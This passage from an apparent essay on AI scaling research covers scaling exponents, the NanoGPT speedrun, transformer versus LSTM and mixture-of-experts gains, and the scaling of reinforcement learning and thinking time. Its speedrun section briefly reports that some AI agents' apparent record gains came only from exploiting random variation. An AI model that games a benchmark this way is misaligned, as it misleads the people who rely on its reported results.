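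This answer also makes the argument harder to test. Liu and Gore excluded undertrained models from their fits because the laws should hold only for large, well-trained models. A result that disagrees with the prediction could always come from models that are too small. A fair test would need a criterion, chosen in advance, for when the laws should apply.

Given such a criterion, several results would refute the argument:

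- Two well-tuned transformers that keep all three mechanisms have different exponents over a wide range of compute. Chen and colleagues report differences of this kind, including for a network that reuses its layers, a change that Liu and Gore expect to alter only coefficients.
- Large models trained on different kinds of text settle at different exponents late in training.
- A network without softmax, but otherwise similar, still follows the one-third time law. The exponents might then be universal, but the proposed reason for them would be wrong.

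An LSTM with a smaller exponent than a transformer would not decide the matter, because the depth premise concerns transformer layers. Results from simpler models do not decide it either. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* found exponents of about 0.31 with an advanced optimiser and 0.12 with ordinary gradient descent, but in random-feature regression, which lacks the softmax mechanism. Liu and Gore also allow that designs with other mechanisms could have better exponents, and hope researchers will find some.

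### The NanoGPT speedrun

Many small constant gains can add up to a large one. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project, participants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on web text as quickly as possible, using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The original model had 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. In a July 2026 study of human and AI effort, METR counted 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026. These records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold gain, though each made training only 4.4% faster on average.

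Much of the gain came from catching up with existing knowledge. METR found that the first 18 or so records mostly imported or adapted known techniques. The later ones, which were more often original, cut the time by 57%, or 2.3-fold, and none contributed more than 8%. Since the total gain was 33-fold, the early records must account for about 14-fold. The total measures how much slower the starting program was than what people could build by 2026.

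The speedrun also measures time, so its gain combines two kinds of improvement. Some records came from reducing the number of operations needed to reach the target, for instance by having the model learn more from each step. Muon, developed for the speedrun, is the best-known example. Other records came from performing the operations faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, mentions a 9% gain in speed from just installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software that runs the training. FlashAttention also speeds up the operations, and in Sanderson and colleagues' larger model it cut training from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing their number.

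METR does not separate the gain from running operations faster from the gain from needing fewer of them, but the essay points out that the first has a limit, because a chip can't be more than 100% busy. If the original program used 40% of the chips' peak speed, better use of the same hardware could contribute at most a factor of 2.5. Switching all the arithmetic to a format that runs twice as fast would raise this limit to 5. The remaining factor of 6 to 13 would have to come from needing fewer operations. The 40% is an assumption, but faster running at the same precision could explain the whole gain only if the original program used just 3% of the chips' peak speed.

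Even the reduction in operations was measured at one small scale. Participants tune everything to one loss target on one set of chips, and the rules do not require a change to work on a larger model. Muon proved useful elsewhere, but we can't assume the same of dozens of changes worth 1% each.

### What one percent costs

METR estimates that each further 1% reduction in training time takes about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. Two leading participants reported spending 142 hours on six records that together saved 9.8%. METR had an AI model estimate the hours behind each of the 82 records, then raised those estimates by 58% to match what the participants reported. The total is about 1,650 hours, or $250,000.

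These figures probably understate the effort, because they leave out the research behind borrowed ideas and the further 500 or so hours one participant spent thinking and talking about the speedrun over a year. Original ideas took about eight times as much work per 1% improvement as borrowed ones.

The cost of speeding up training stayed roughly the same as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although METR had expected it to rise as the easy ideas ran out. At that rate, halving the time again would take about 1,100 hours, or about $170,000. METR doubts that the cost would stay constant over a much wider range.

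METR then tested how much AI agents could improve the record by themselves. It gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and AI use, and they started from the 85.56-second record set in March 2026. Repeated runs showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only from exploiting random variation. The best results were gains of about 1.5% from Claude Opus 4.8 and about 1% from GPT-5.5, equal to one or two typical human records.

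METR calculated the budget at which people would have achieved as much as each model for the same money. It was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5, about 1% of the human total. These estimates are sensitive to the assumed cost of human work, and rise to $14,400 and $9,400 if a 1% gain takes people $10,000 of effort. METR tested only agents working alone, and people working with AI might do better than either people or agents alone.

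The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's. One idea the maintainer rejected was to stop updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. It was too closely fitted to this contest. The best accepted idea was GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, which saved about 0.4% of the time but no operations. Most of the rest was fine adjustment of settings, which the maintainer considered less useful for other models.

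## Design improvements worth more at larger scale

Replacing LSTMs with transformers is the best-documented design change whose gain grew with compute. The gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, probably also grows with compute. The same is probably true of several ways of making better use of a transformer's depth, though their gain grows far more slowly.

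### Why transformers make better use of long texts

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads text one token at a time and keeps everything it retains about earlier text in a fixed-length list of numbers, called its memory. At each token, learned switches called gates set how much of the memory to erase, how much new information to add and how much to pass on. The network can therefore use a name mentioned 500 tokens ago only if that information has survived 500 updates.

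A transformer keeps a separate set of numbers for every earlier token. In each layer, an operation called attention compares the current token with all the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and adds up their information in proportion to the weights. The model can therefore use a name from 500 tokens ago as easily as the previous word. But the compute for these comparisons grows with the length of the text.

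Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss at each position in a text and found that LSTMs did about as well as transformers on early tokens but worse on later ones. Chen and colleagues cite the transformer's use of long contexts as the reason its loss falls faster with model size. This ability plausibly matters more at larger scale because small models predict mostly from the last few words, which an LSTM remembers well enough. Once a larger model has learned those short-range patterns, more of what remains to be learned depends on distant text.

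### Measuring the gain over the LSTM

Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters and transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million on the same web text. To set the learning rate, they tried eight values at each of 11 widths in short trial runs, then fitted a rule for each architecture that relates the best rate to model size. The full runs used 40 tokens per parameter. They took the lowest loss at each compute budget from 10^16 FLOP upwards, subtracted a floor of 1.9, and fitted a power law to the results.

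The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the lines to the compute budgets of 2017, the year transformers appeared, gives a gain of about 77 times. Other estimates are similar. Ho and colleagues (2024) attributed a factor of 60 to the transition from LSTMs to transformers, and Sanderson and colleagues estimated a factor of 20 to 50 at about 10^19 FLOP.

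The larger figures are extrapolated. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP, but the fitted LSTM line reaches a reducible loss of 2.5 only at around 8 × 10^17 FLOP. The 77-fold gap between the lines occurs where the LSTM uses roughly 5 × 10^19 FLOP, several hundred times the compute of any LSTM in the experiment.

Gundlach and colleagues' sensitivity test widens and narrows the gap between the two exponents by 25%. Applying that test to the 2017 figure alone, with the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, gives a range of roughly 35 to 190. The gain is substantial throughout that range, but its exact size is unknown.

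An objection that is harder to answer is that the LSTM had only one layer at every size. In the largest LSTM, the table that represents the 50,257 vocabulary entries takes up 19.3 million of the 20.5 million parameters, leaving about 1.2 million for the recurrent layer. The largest transformer has 16 layers, which hold more than half of its 29 million parameters. The experiment compares a network that gets deeper as it grows with one that only gets wider, so some of the difference in slope may come from depth rather than attention.

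Gundlach and colleagues had reasons for using one layer. A 2017 study by Melis and colleagues had found single-layer LSTMs competitive at about 10 million parameters, and their own two-layer LSTMs did worse at every size and had a lower scaling exponent. Simply stacking a second layer therefore doesn't help small LSTMs, but a deep LSTM with the shortcut connections that make deep transformers trainable might scale differently.

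The length of the training passages could bias the result either way. Both architectures processed only 128 tokens at a time, so the transformer had little distant text to use, and its advantage might be larger on longer passages. But the LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, following the 2017 recipe, which limited what it could learn about the start of each passage.

Better LSTM settings could also narrow the gap, because Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, whereas researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. They improved the old LSTM recipe where they could. For example, removing dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. But Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech, which makes it less likely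 that the gap is purely a tuning error.

### How mixture-of-experts models work

In an ordinary, or dense, transformer, every token passes through every layer in full. Most of the parameters are in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after attention has gathered information from the others. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feed-forward layer with a set of smaller networks called experts, and handles each token as follows:

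1. A small network called the router gives every expert a score for the token.
2. The layer selects the few experts with the highest scores and skips the rest.
3. The selected experts process the token.
4. The layer combines their outputs and passes the result on.

The router learns along with the experts. Developers usually add a penalty that spreads tokens across the experts, because overusing a few would leave the others idle.

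A mixture-of-experts model can store many more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeekMoE has 16 billion parameters but uses 2.8 billion per token. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it performs about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters.

The size of the experts also matters. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) split each expert into several smaller ones and sent each token to proportionally more of them. The computation in the experts stays the same, but the layer can combine them in many more ways. There are 64 ways to choose 1 expert from 64, but about 10^17 ways to choose 8 from 512. Splitting the experts further eventually stops being worthwhile because the router needs too much compute.

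### How much mixture-of-experts models gain

Gundlach and colleagues treated the gain as a constant factor of 2, based on earlier comparisons. One of these found slightly less than 2, another found substantially less, and a third found more but did not compare models at equal compute. Forethought objects that in newer studies the gain is larger and grows with scale.

| Estimate | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at 10^22 FLOP | Gain at 10^25 FLOP |
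|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tian and colleagues, with 3.1% of experts active | about 4.5 | just over 7 | about 15 |
| Krajewski and colleagues | 20 | between 20 and 40 | about 40 |

Tian and colleagues published the figure for 10^22 FLOP, and their fitted formula gives the other two. Under that formula, the gain grows by about 26% for each tenfold increase in compute and passes 10 at around 2 × 10^23 FLOP.

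They tested the prediction with a mixture-of-experts model that has 17.5 billion parameters but uses only 0.85 billion per token. It reached a lower loss than a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens, and did slightly better on benchmarks, with about one-seventh of the compute. The mixture-of-experts model needs more memory, however, because it stores nearly three times as many parameters.

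Part of the disagreement with Gundlach and colleagues is about which models to count. They studied progress up to 2023 and acknowledge that later ways of choosing the number of experts might bring gains that grow with scale. A factor of 2 may be fair for the older designs but too low for current ones.

The difference between the two newer estimates is harder to explain. Krajewski and colleagues activated one sixty-fourth of the expert parameters for each token, and Tian and colleagues found that activating a smaller share always increased the gain. But applying the Tian formula to settings that match Krajewski's raises the gain at 10^20 FLOP only to about 5.5, still far below 20.

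Tian and colleagues' estimate is probably safer at that budget. They trained more than 300 models at budgets of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and fitted separate learning rate and batch size rules for dense and mixture-of-experts models. Separate rules matter because each expert learns from only some of the tokens in a batch, so mixture-of-experts models need larger batches. Krajewski and colleagues' largest model had 3.7 billion parameters, of which about 86 million were active. Even with 130 billion training tokens, the most they used for any model, it would have used less than 10^20 FLOP.

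Their figure for 10^25 FLOP is even less reliable. A forecast five orders of magnitude beyond the data depends heavily on the fitted loss floor, and theirs is only 0.47. They predict a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the floors of about 1.7 to 2.0 that other teams have fitted to web text. Differences in tokenisers and text may explain some of this gap.

Clark and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2022, predicting that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models as both grew. Krajewski and colleagues point out that the 2022 study trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens, which was too little text for its larger models. They argue that this shortage affects mixture-of-experts models more. Their own formula doesn't support that claim, because its data penalty at 130 billion tokens is lower for mixture-of-experts models (0.72) than for dense ones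 (1.04). The fixed amount of text is a flaw in the 2022 study, but it may not fully explain the result.

*Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares five earlier scaling laws and finds that each omitted at least one of total parameters, active parameters, training tokens, expert size and share of always-active experts. Each law therefore covers a different set of possible designs. It is also unclear whether the exponent improves. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants. The evidence suggests that the gain grows with scale and is already several-fold at 10^22 FLOP, but nobody seems to have measured it well at the compute used to train the largest models.

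### Getting more from depth

Each layer of a standard transformer adds its output to a running total, which the next layer reads. As the total grows, each new contribution becomes a smaller share of it, and the deepest layers may barely change the prediction. Chen and colleagues tested three remedies. They divided the layers into an opening section, a core and a closing section of roughly equal size.

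- The boundary operator rescales the running total to a standard size and adds back a copy of the opening section's output. In their notation this is Norm(h) + αe, where h is the running total, e is the opening section's output and α sets how much of it to add. The network applies the operator before each pass through the core and again before the closing section.
- Looping sends each token through the core more than once with the same weights. This adds computation without adding parameters. In an alternative version, each pass has its own weights.
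- Growth starts training with two passes through the core and switches to four partway through the run. If each pass has its own weights, the new layers begin as copies of the trained ones.

The gains below are relative to a standard transformer. Chen and colleagues give some of them only as ratios between designs, and the remaining values follow from those ratios.

| Design | Gain at 10^18 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP |
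|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer with more layers | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Boundary operator | 1.12 | 1.25 |
| Boundary operator and two passes, shared weights | 1.10 | 1.26 |
| Boundary operator and two passes, separate weights | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Boundary operator and growth, shared weights | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Boundary operator and growth, separate weights | 1.30 | 1.55 |

Extra layers alone bring the same gain at every scale. The boundary operator's gain rises with compute, and adding a second pass with the same weights hardly increases it. So the 1.36-fold gain in looped models comes from the boundary operator and from increasing the number of passes during training. Separate weights add a further gain that is about the same at every scale.

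Chen and colleagues tuned each design separately, first searching for the best settings in a small model trained on a billion tokens. They then found the best ratio of tokens to parameters, which was 5 for the standard transformer, 6 with the boundary operator and 7 or 8 with growth. Next they chose when to add the extra passes, usually between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training. Finally, they fitted a rule for lowering the learning rate as the model grows. This reduced the reported gains, because an unchanged learning rate harms the standard transformer most.

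To test the fitted law, they trained a growing model that finished with 7.4 billion parameters, using 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, about eight times the largest budget in the fit. Its loss was 0.03 lower than predicted. The gain over a standard transformer at this budget is 1.8, but this figure relies on extrapolating the standard transformer's curve, because they did not train one of that size. A gain of 1.8 corresponds to a difference in loss of only about 0.05 at this scale, so a prediction error of 0.03 is fairly large, though it favours the new design.

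The same model matched an estimated benchmark score for the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 with about a twentieth of the compute. Most of that saving must have causes other than the model's design, such as better training text, because the gain over a standard transformer trained on the same text is only a factor of 1.8.

The projected gain of 2.7 at 10^25 FLOP comes from a small difference in slope. Growth with separate weights raises the exponent from 0.1113 to 0.1168 on one dataset and by a similar amount on another. This improvement is real if the designs share a floor, as the fits assume, but the gain is still moderate at any amount of compute a developer could use today. It grows by about 11% with each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's fitted gain over the LSTM nearly doubles.

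Looping was more useful when text was scarce. Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes through 100 million tokens and compared using more compute to enlarge the model with using it to run the core more times. Enlarging the model at a fixed weight decay led to overfitting, but retuning the weight decay at each size reduced it. Running the core more times at a fixed model size matched the best loss of the retuned models with 2.2 times less compute. The best number of passes through the core rose from about one at the smallest compute budget to about seven at the largest.

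Giving each pass its own weights did not have this benefit. The best weight decay also rose with the number of stored parameters but hardly changed with the number of passes. Both results support the explanation that overfitting depends on how many parameters a model stores.

### What makes a change alter the exponent

According to Chen and colleagues, removing a design's wasted compute improves the constant if the design wastes the same share at every size, and the exponent if that share grows with the model. The best standard transformers get deeper as compute increases, so a problem that affects deep layers does more harm at larger scale.

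When Chen and colleagues widened models without adding layers, the boundary operator still helped but its gain no longer grew, which directly supports this account. They also estimated how many layers contribute to a prediction by reading out a provisional prediction after each layer and finding where it comes close to the final one. At 10^20 FLOP, a deep standard transformer had 20 effective layers, a model with the same number of layers plus the boundary operator had 24, and the growing model had 36. This measure is only a proxy, because a layer that changes the prediction slightly may still matter.

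The growth rule has a similar effect in a very different kind of network, built from units modelled on brain cells. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) found that adding units improved predictions of text much faster when the number of connections per unit grew in proportion to the number of units. When the number of connections per unit was fixed, it became a bottleneck, and the same units seemed to scale less well.

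A design can also improve the exponent by matching the structure of its task. A neural force field predicts the forces on atoms from their positions. When a molecule is rotated, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. An equivariant network has this rule built in, whereas an ordinary network has to learn it from examples in many orientations. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) cites a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh in which equivariance suited to the task changed the exponents for parameters, data and compute.

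This result counts against the view that the data alone fix the exponent, since the networks learn the same task. It counts less against Liu and Gore's argument that general features of language models fix the exponent, because force fields don't predict tokens. Wang also describes experiments on artificial hierarchical languages in which convolutional networks scaled faster than transformers. Convolutional networks combine neighbouring tokens into larger and larger groups, as the rules that generated the languages do.

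Wang proposes a general explanation. Suppose a task consists of many components, ranked by importance, and failing to learn component j adds j^(−b) to the loss. A network that has learned the first k components has a remaining loss of about

k^(1−b)/(b − 1)

If k grows with resources R as R^ρ, the loss falls as R^(−ρ(b−1)). The task determines b, which describes how quickly the components become less important. The design and training method determine ρ, which describes how quickly the number of components the network learns grows with resources.

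For example, if b is 1.6, a design that learns twice as many components at every budget improves the constant, lowering the loss by 34%. A design that raises ρ from 0.25 to 0.60 improves the exponent from 0.15 to 0.36. If a design can never represent some components, its loss has a higher floor.

Real networks may skip a difficult component and learn less important ones first. Wang proves that the exponent can then take any value from ρ(b − 1) to the smaller of b − 1 and ρb. Here ρ describes only the unbroken run of components from the top of the ranking. With b at 1.6 and ρ at 0.25, this range is 0.15 to 0.40. Two designs that get stuck on the same important component could therefore scale differently.

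The framework explains how designs can share an exponent on one task and differ on another, but this flexibility is also a weakness, because almost any result fits some choice of ρ. To address this, Wang proposes measuring what a network has learned without using its loss curve, then predicting the curve from that measurement. The most demanding test would use two designs and two tasks, where the design that learns faster on one task learns more slowly on the other. If the framework is right, the design with the better exponent should also change from one task to the other. Wang describes this test but has not run it on large language models.

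Even a clear difference in slope may not be enough to identify its cause. In one comparison that Wang discusses, a mixture-of-experts model that looped its middle layers scaled better than a model without looping. The two had nearly the same compute per token and number of parameters, but they also differed in width, number of experts and attention settings. The experiment therefore shows that the combination of changes scales better, but it doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

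### Gains that shrink with scale

Conversely, a design change loses value with scale if larger models work well without it, or if it uses up something they need.

Data filtering may become less useful at larger scale, for two reasons. Mohri and colleagues found that large enough models can learn from very noisy text and are not much harmed by irrelevant material, so they need filtering less. Filtering also discards text, and training needs more text as compute grows. This may help explain why raw text overtook the filtered sets in their experiments.

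*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) describes a similar reversal with images and captions from the web. A common filter kept about 10% of the pool and helped at small budgets. Its advantage shrank as compute increased, and beyond 450 million training iterations the unfiltered data gave better results. By then, a model trained on the filtered data had seen each example about 32 times, and each repetition improved it less. The unfiltered examples were less useful at first but lost value more slowly because they were repeated less often.

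The reversal depends on the ratio of compute to available data, so with ten times as much data it might come much later. Good data selection is still worthwhile for developers with plenty of text. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of each other in compute efficiency, and its creators reported a tenfold gain for a newer, more carefully filtered dataset. A filter chosen in small experiments may be too strict for the final run, so developers should set its strictness for the planned budget.

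The optimiser Muon may be another case. When Chen and colleagues widened networks at a fixed depth, Muon kept a constant advantage over Adam, in line with Qiu and colleagues' results. When width and depth grew together, the advantage shrank. Wen and colleagues had also reported a shrinking advantage, which Qiu and colleagues attributed to poor tuning. Chen and colleagues' result suggests that depth may contribute, though they did not establish why. If depth is responsible, experiments that only widen the network would not show the decline.

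## Adding compute to reinforcement learning and to thinking time

Researchers judged nearly all the designs discussed so far by their pretraining loss. Developers can also add compute after pretraining, either by training a model further with reinforcement learning or by running it for longer on each question once it is in use.

Reinforcement learning suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems or programs that must pass a test. In a common version, the model writes several solutions to the same problem and a checker marks each one right or wrong. The training algorithm then makes the solutions that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. If the solutions are all right or all wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This training therefore works only on a model that already succeeds some of the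 time, which developers get from pretraining.

A model can use extra compute to reason for longer before it answers, or to make several separate attempts. Reinforcement learning trains models to use long reasoning well, so the returns to training and to thinking time are hard to separate.

### A curve with a ceiling

Pretraining loss follows a power law, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, found that an S-shaped curve fits reinforcement learning better:

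R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R(C) is the pass rate, the share of test problems that the model solves after C units of reinforcement learning compute, and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute increases. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R0 to A, and B sets how steep the rise is. A lower Cmid or a higher B mostly means that the model approaches the same ceiling with less compute.

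The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. Khatri and colleagues first tried changes one at a time in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. They combined the best ones into a recipe called ScaleRL, then reverted each component in turn in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

In the first round, two technical choices raised the ceiling a great deal. One was the formula that turns rewards into parameter updates. The popular DAPO formula can ignore a token once its probability has shifted too far, whereas CISPO keeps the token and only caps its weight. The other was numerical precision. The program that generates the solutions and the program that trains on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. Using 32-bit arithmetic in the network's last layer reduced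 this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

Longer solutions, larger batches and a larger base model also raised the ceiling. Other choices mostly changed how quickly training approached it. For example, sending updated parameters to the chips that generate solutions, without waiting for a whole batch to finish, leaves fewer chips idle. Different ways of rescaling the rewards made little difference to either the ceiling or the speed.

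This division was less clear in the second round, when Khatri and colleagues reverted single components of ScaleRL and nearly all the variants reached about the same ceiling. Going back to DAPO, for instance, lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77 but left the ceiling almost unchanged. The components seem to overlap, as they do in pretraining, because several fix the same instabilities. A component that raises the ceiling of a poor recipe may therefore only speed up a good one.

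### When the early leader loses

A short comparison of two versions of ScaleRL can mislead, as their fitted constants show. One version lets the model write up to 14,000 tokens per solution (A = 0.610, B = 1.92, Cmid = 2,542 GPU-hours). The other allows about 32,000 (A = 0.645, B = 1.89, Cmid = 11,272 GPU-hours). In the table, the model is assumed to solve 30% of the problems before training.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, 14,000 tokens | Pass rate, 32,000 tokens |
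|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 42% | 31% |
| 5,000 | 54% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 59% | 45% |
| 20,000 | 60% | 56% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

At 5,000 GPU-hours the shorter limit scores far higher, and the longer one would need about 18,000 GPU-hours to reach the same score. The curves cross at about 35,000 GPU-hours. A starting pass rate of 20% would move the crossing to about 40,000, and one of 40% would move it to about 28,000. Beyond the crossing the longer limit scores higher, and no amount of training takes the 14,000-token version to 62%. The compute-equivalent gain, measured from the longer version's budget, is then infinite.

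The two ceilings differ by 3.5 percentage points, and Khatri and colleagues put the error on each at about 2 points, so the size of the final lead is uncertain. But when they extended the longer-solution run, it overtook the other, as the fit had predicted. They advise choosing the recipe with the highest ceiling first and considering speed afterwards. That is sensible for a developer planning a very long run, but one with only 10,000 GPU-hours should put speed first.

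The ceiling is also specific to one base model and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues trained on the same problems repeatedly, so a larger or harder set might raise the ceiling without any change to the algorithm.

### How far the forecasts reach

The largest test was a single run of 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run levelled off near 65%. A power law fitted to the same data would have predicted 100%.

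This test is less demanding than it sounds, because the forecast came from the first half of the same run. According to the fitted curve, the model had already made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would make 98% by 100,000, leaving little to predict. A run on Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, extended the forecast proportionally further, from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, but its curve was also about 90% complete when the forecast began. By comparison, forecasts of pretraining loss often cover several orders of magnitude of compute.

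Unstable recipes can't be forecast this way. The original baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its solutions exceeded the length limit.

Re-optimising may be more predictable. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, in reinforcement learning outside language modelling, the best model size and batch size follow power laws in training compute.

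### Returns to longer thinking and more attempts

One of the o1 model's launch charts plots its score on a mathematics competition against the compute used for thinking. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from this chart that the score rose from roughly 20% to 80% when compute per question increased a hundredfold. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same slope on another version of the competition, and so did several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles. For some other combinations of model and test, scores level off before 80% or rise more slowly. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and the tests favour careful reasoning.

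Repeated attempts have a simple theory. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would succeed at least once in 16 attempts 56% of the time. But an average pass rate hides large differences between problems. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest averages 50%, and more attempts would not raise its score. Repeated sampling helps only if something can pick out the correct attempt. A test suite can do this for a program, but nothing comparable exists for an essay.

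In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. This steadily raised the share of puzzles the models solved on the first attempt. Except in the smallest model, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly rose and sometimes fell slightly. Spending the same compute on more pretraining often raised the share solved within 16 attempts further.

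On easy puzzles, the training mainly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Much of the benefit is therefore that the model now solves on the first attempt problems that used to take it several. That is worth a lot to users, who would otherwise pay for the extra attempts and for checking them.

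### The exchange rate in board games

The idea of trading training compute for thinking time is older than reasoning models. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero to train about 200 networks to play Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. An AlphaZero network learns by playing against itself and searches a tree of possible moves before each turn. Jones could vary the size of that tree after training, from 1 position to 512.

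On a nine-by-nine board, a tenfold increase in training compute made up for about a 15-fold cut in search compute at the same playing strength, until the search had shrunk to a single position. Jones had thought that search needed much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's later explanation was that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

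Whether to add compute to training or to search depends on how often people will use the system. If Jones's rate held everywhere, the search compute needed per use would fall as training compute to the power −1.18, since log₁₀ 15 ≈ 1.18. Total compute would then be lowest when training takes about 1.2 times as much as all later uses combined. A model that answers billions of questions should therefore get far more training than one built to work on a single hard problem.

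Hex is a favourable case, with fixed rules and perfect records of who won. The rate for language models could be quite different.

### Ord's argument about reinforcement learning

Ord compares o1's charts for reinforcement learning and thinking time. Increasing reinforcement learning compute a hundredfold raised the score from about 33% to 66%, half the slope for thinking time. At these rates, going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute but only 100 times the thinking time. A later chart covering o1 and o3 is consistent with this, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute. After roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, o3 also needed about a third as many tokens for the same score.

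Ord then estimates that matching one step between GPT generations, which used about 100 times the pretraining compute, would require 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. This assumes that the step is equivalent to a 1,000-fold increase in thinking time.

Until 2025 the poor returns hardly mattered, because reinforcement learning was a small part of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute raises total training compute by about 9%, but increasing it tenfold once it equals pretraining raises the total 5.5-fold. Ord concludes that by November 2025 the period when reinforcement learning could be scaled up with little effect on total compute was nearly over, and that most later gains from the method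 would require longer thinking, which takes more compute every time the model is used.

The million-fold figure is the weakest part of the argument. Ord cites Jones and a 2023 analysis by Villalobos and Atkinson for the exchange rate between training and thinking time. But at Jones's rate, 100 times the training is equivalent to 15 × 15 = 225 times the search. Doubling the orders of magnitude (squaring 225) then gives about 50,000, which is a twentieth of Ord's figure but would still be impractical.

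Ord's slope may not be general either. With ScaleRL's constants for 14,000-token solutions, going from 20% to 80% of the way to the ceiling takes only about four times the compute, and the curve soon flattens after that, whereas o1's score rose steadily over three orders of magnitude of compute. Such different curves suggest that the returns depend heavily on the recipe, the base model and the problems. Ord's slope comes mainly from one company's charts for one competition. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin, and adds that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

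In the forum discussion of *How well does RL scale*, an earlier version of the essay, one commenter argued that the comparison overlooks the main purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to raise the level at which longer thinking stops helping. If so, 100 times the thinking time can't replace 10,000 times the training on the hardest problems. Ord replied that models still need to think for longer, so the cost per use still rises. The commenter expected customers to pay more for longer and more valuable tasks. Ord thought this plausible for some industrial uses but not for consumers, who were paying about a dollar a day and could not pay a thousand times that.

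Another commenter pointed out that Ord's explanation doesn't account for the shallower slope. Ord had linked the poor scaling to how little information reinforcement learning gets from each operation, less than a ten-thousandth as much as pretraining. But a constant inefficiency shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic axis without making it flatter. The inefficiency would have to grow during training to make the slope shallower.

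### Whether larger base models gain more

There are good reasons to suspect that reinforcement learning helps stronger base models more, which would make it a scale-dependent improvement. A weak model rarely succeeds, so the algorithm has little to reinforce, and Forethought mentions reports that small models level off much lower than large ones. In the ScaleRL experiments, Scout had a fitted ceiling of 0.71 and surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. But Scout also had a different architecture, so this comparison is only suggestive.

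Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran a more controlled test. They applied one algorithm to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which share an architecture, and measured the share of mathematics problems that each model got wrong. On logarithmic axes this share fell along a straight line as compute grew, and the line was steeper for larger models:

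k(N) = Kmax/(1 + N0/N)

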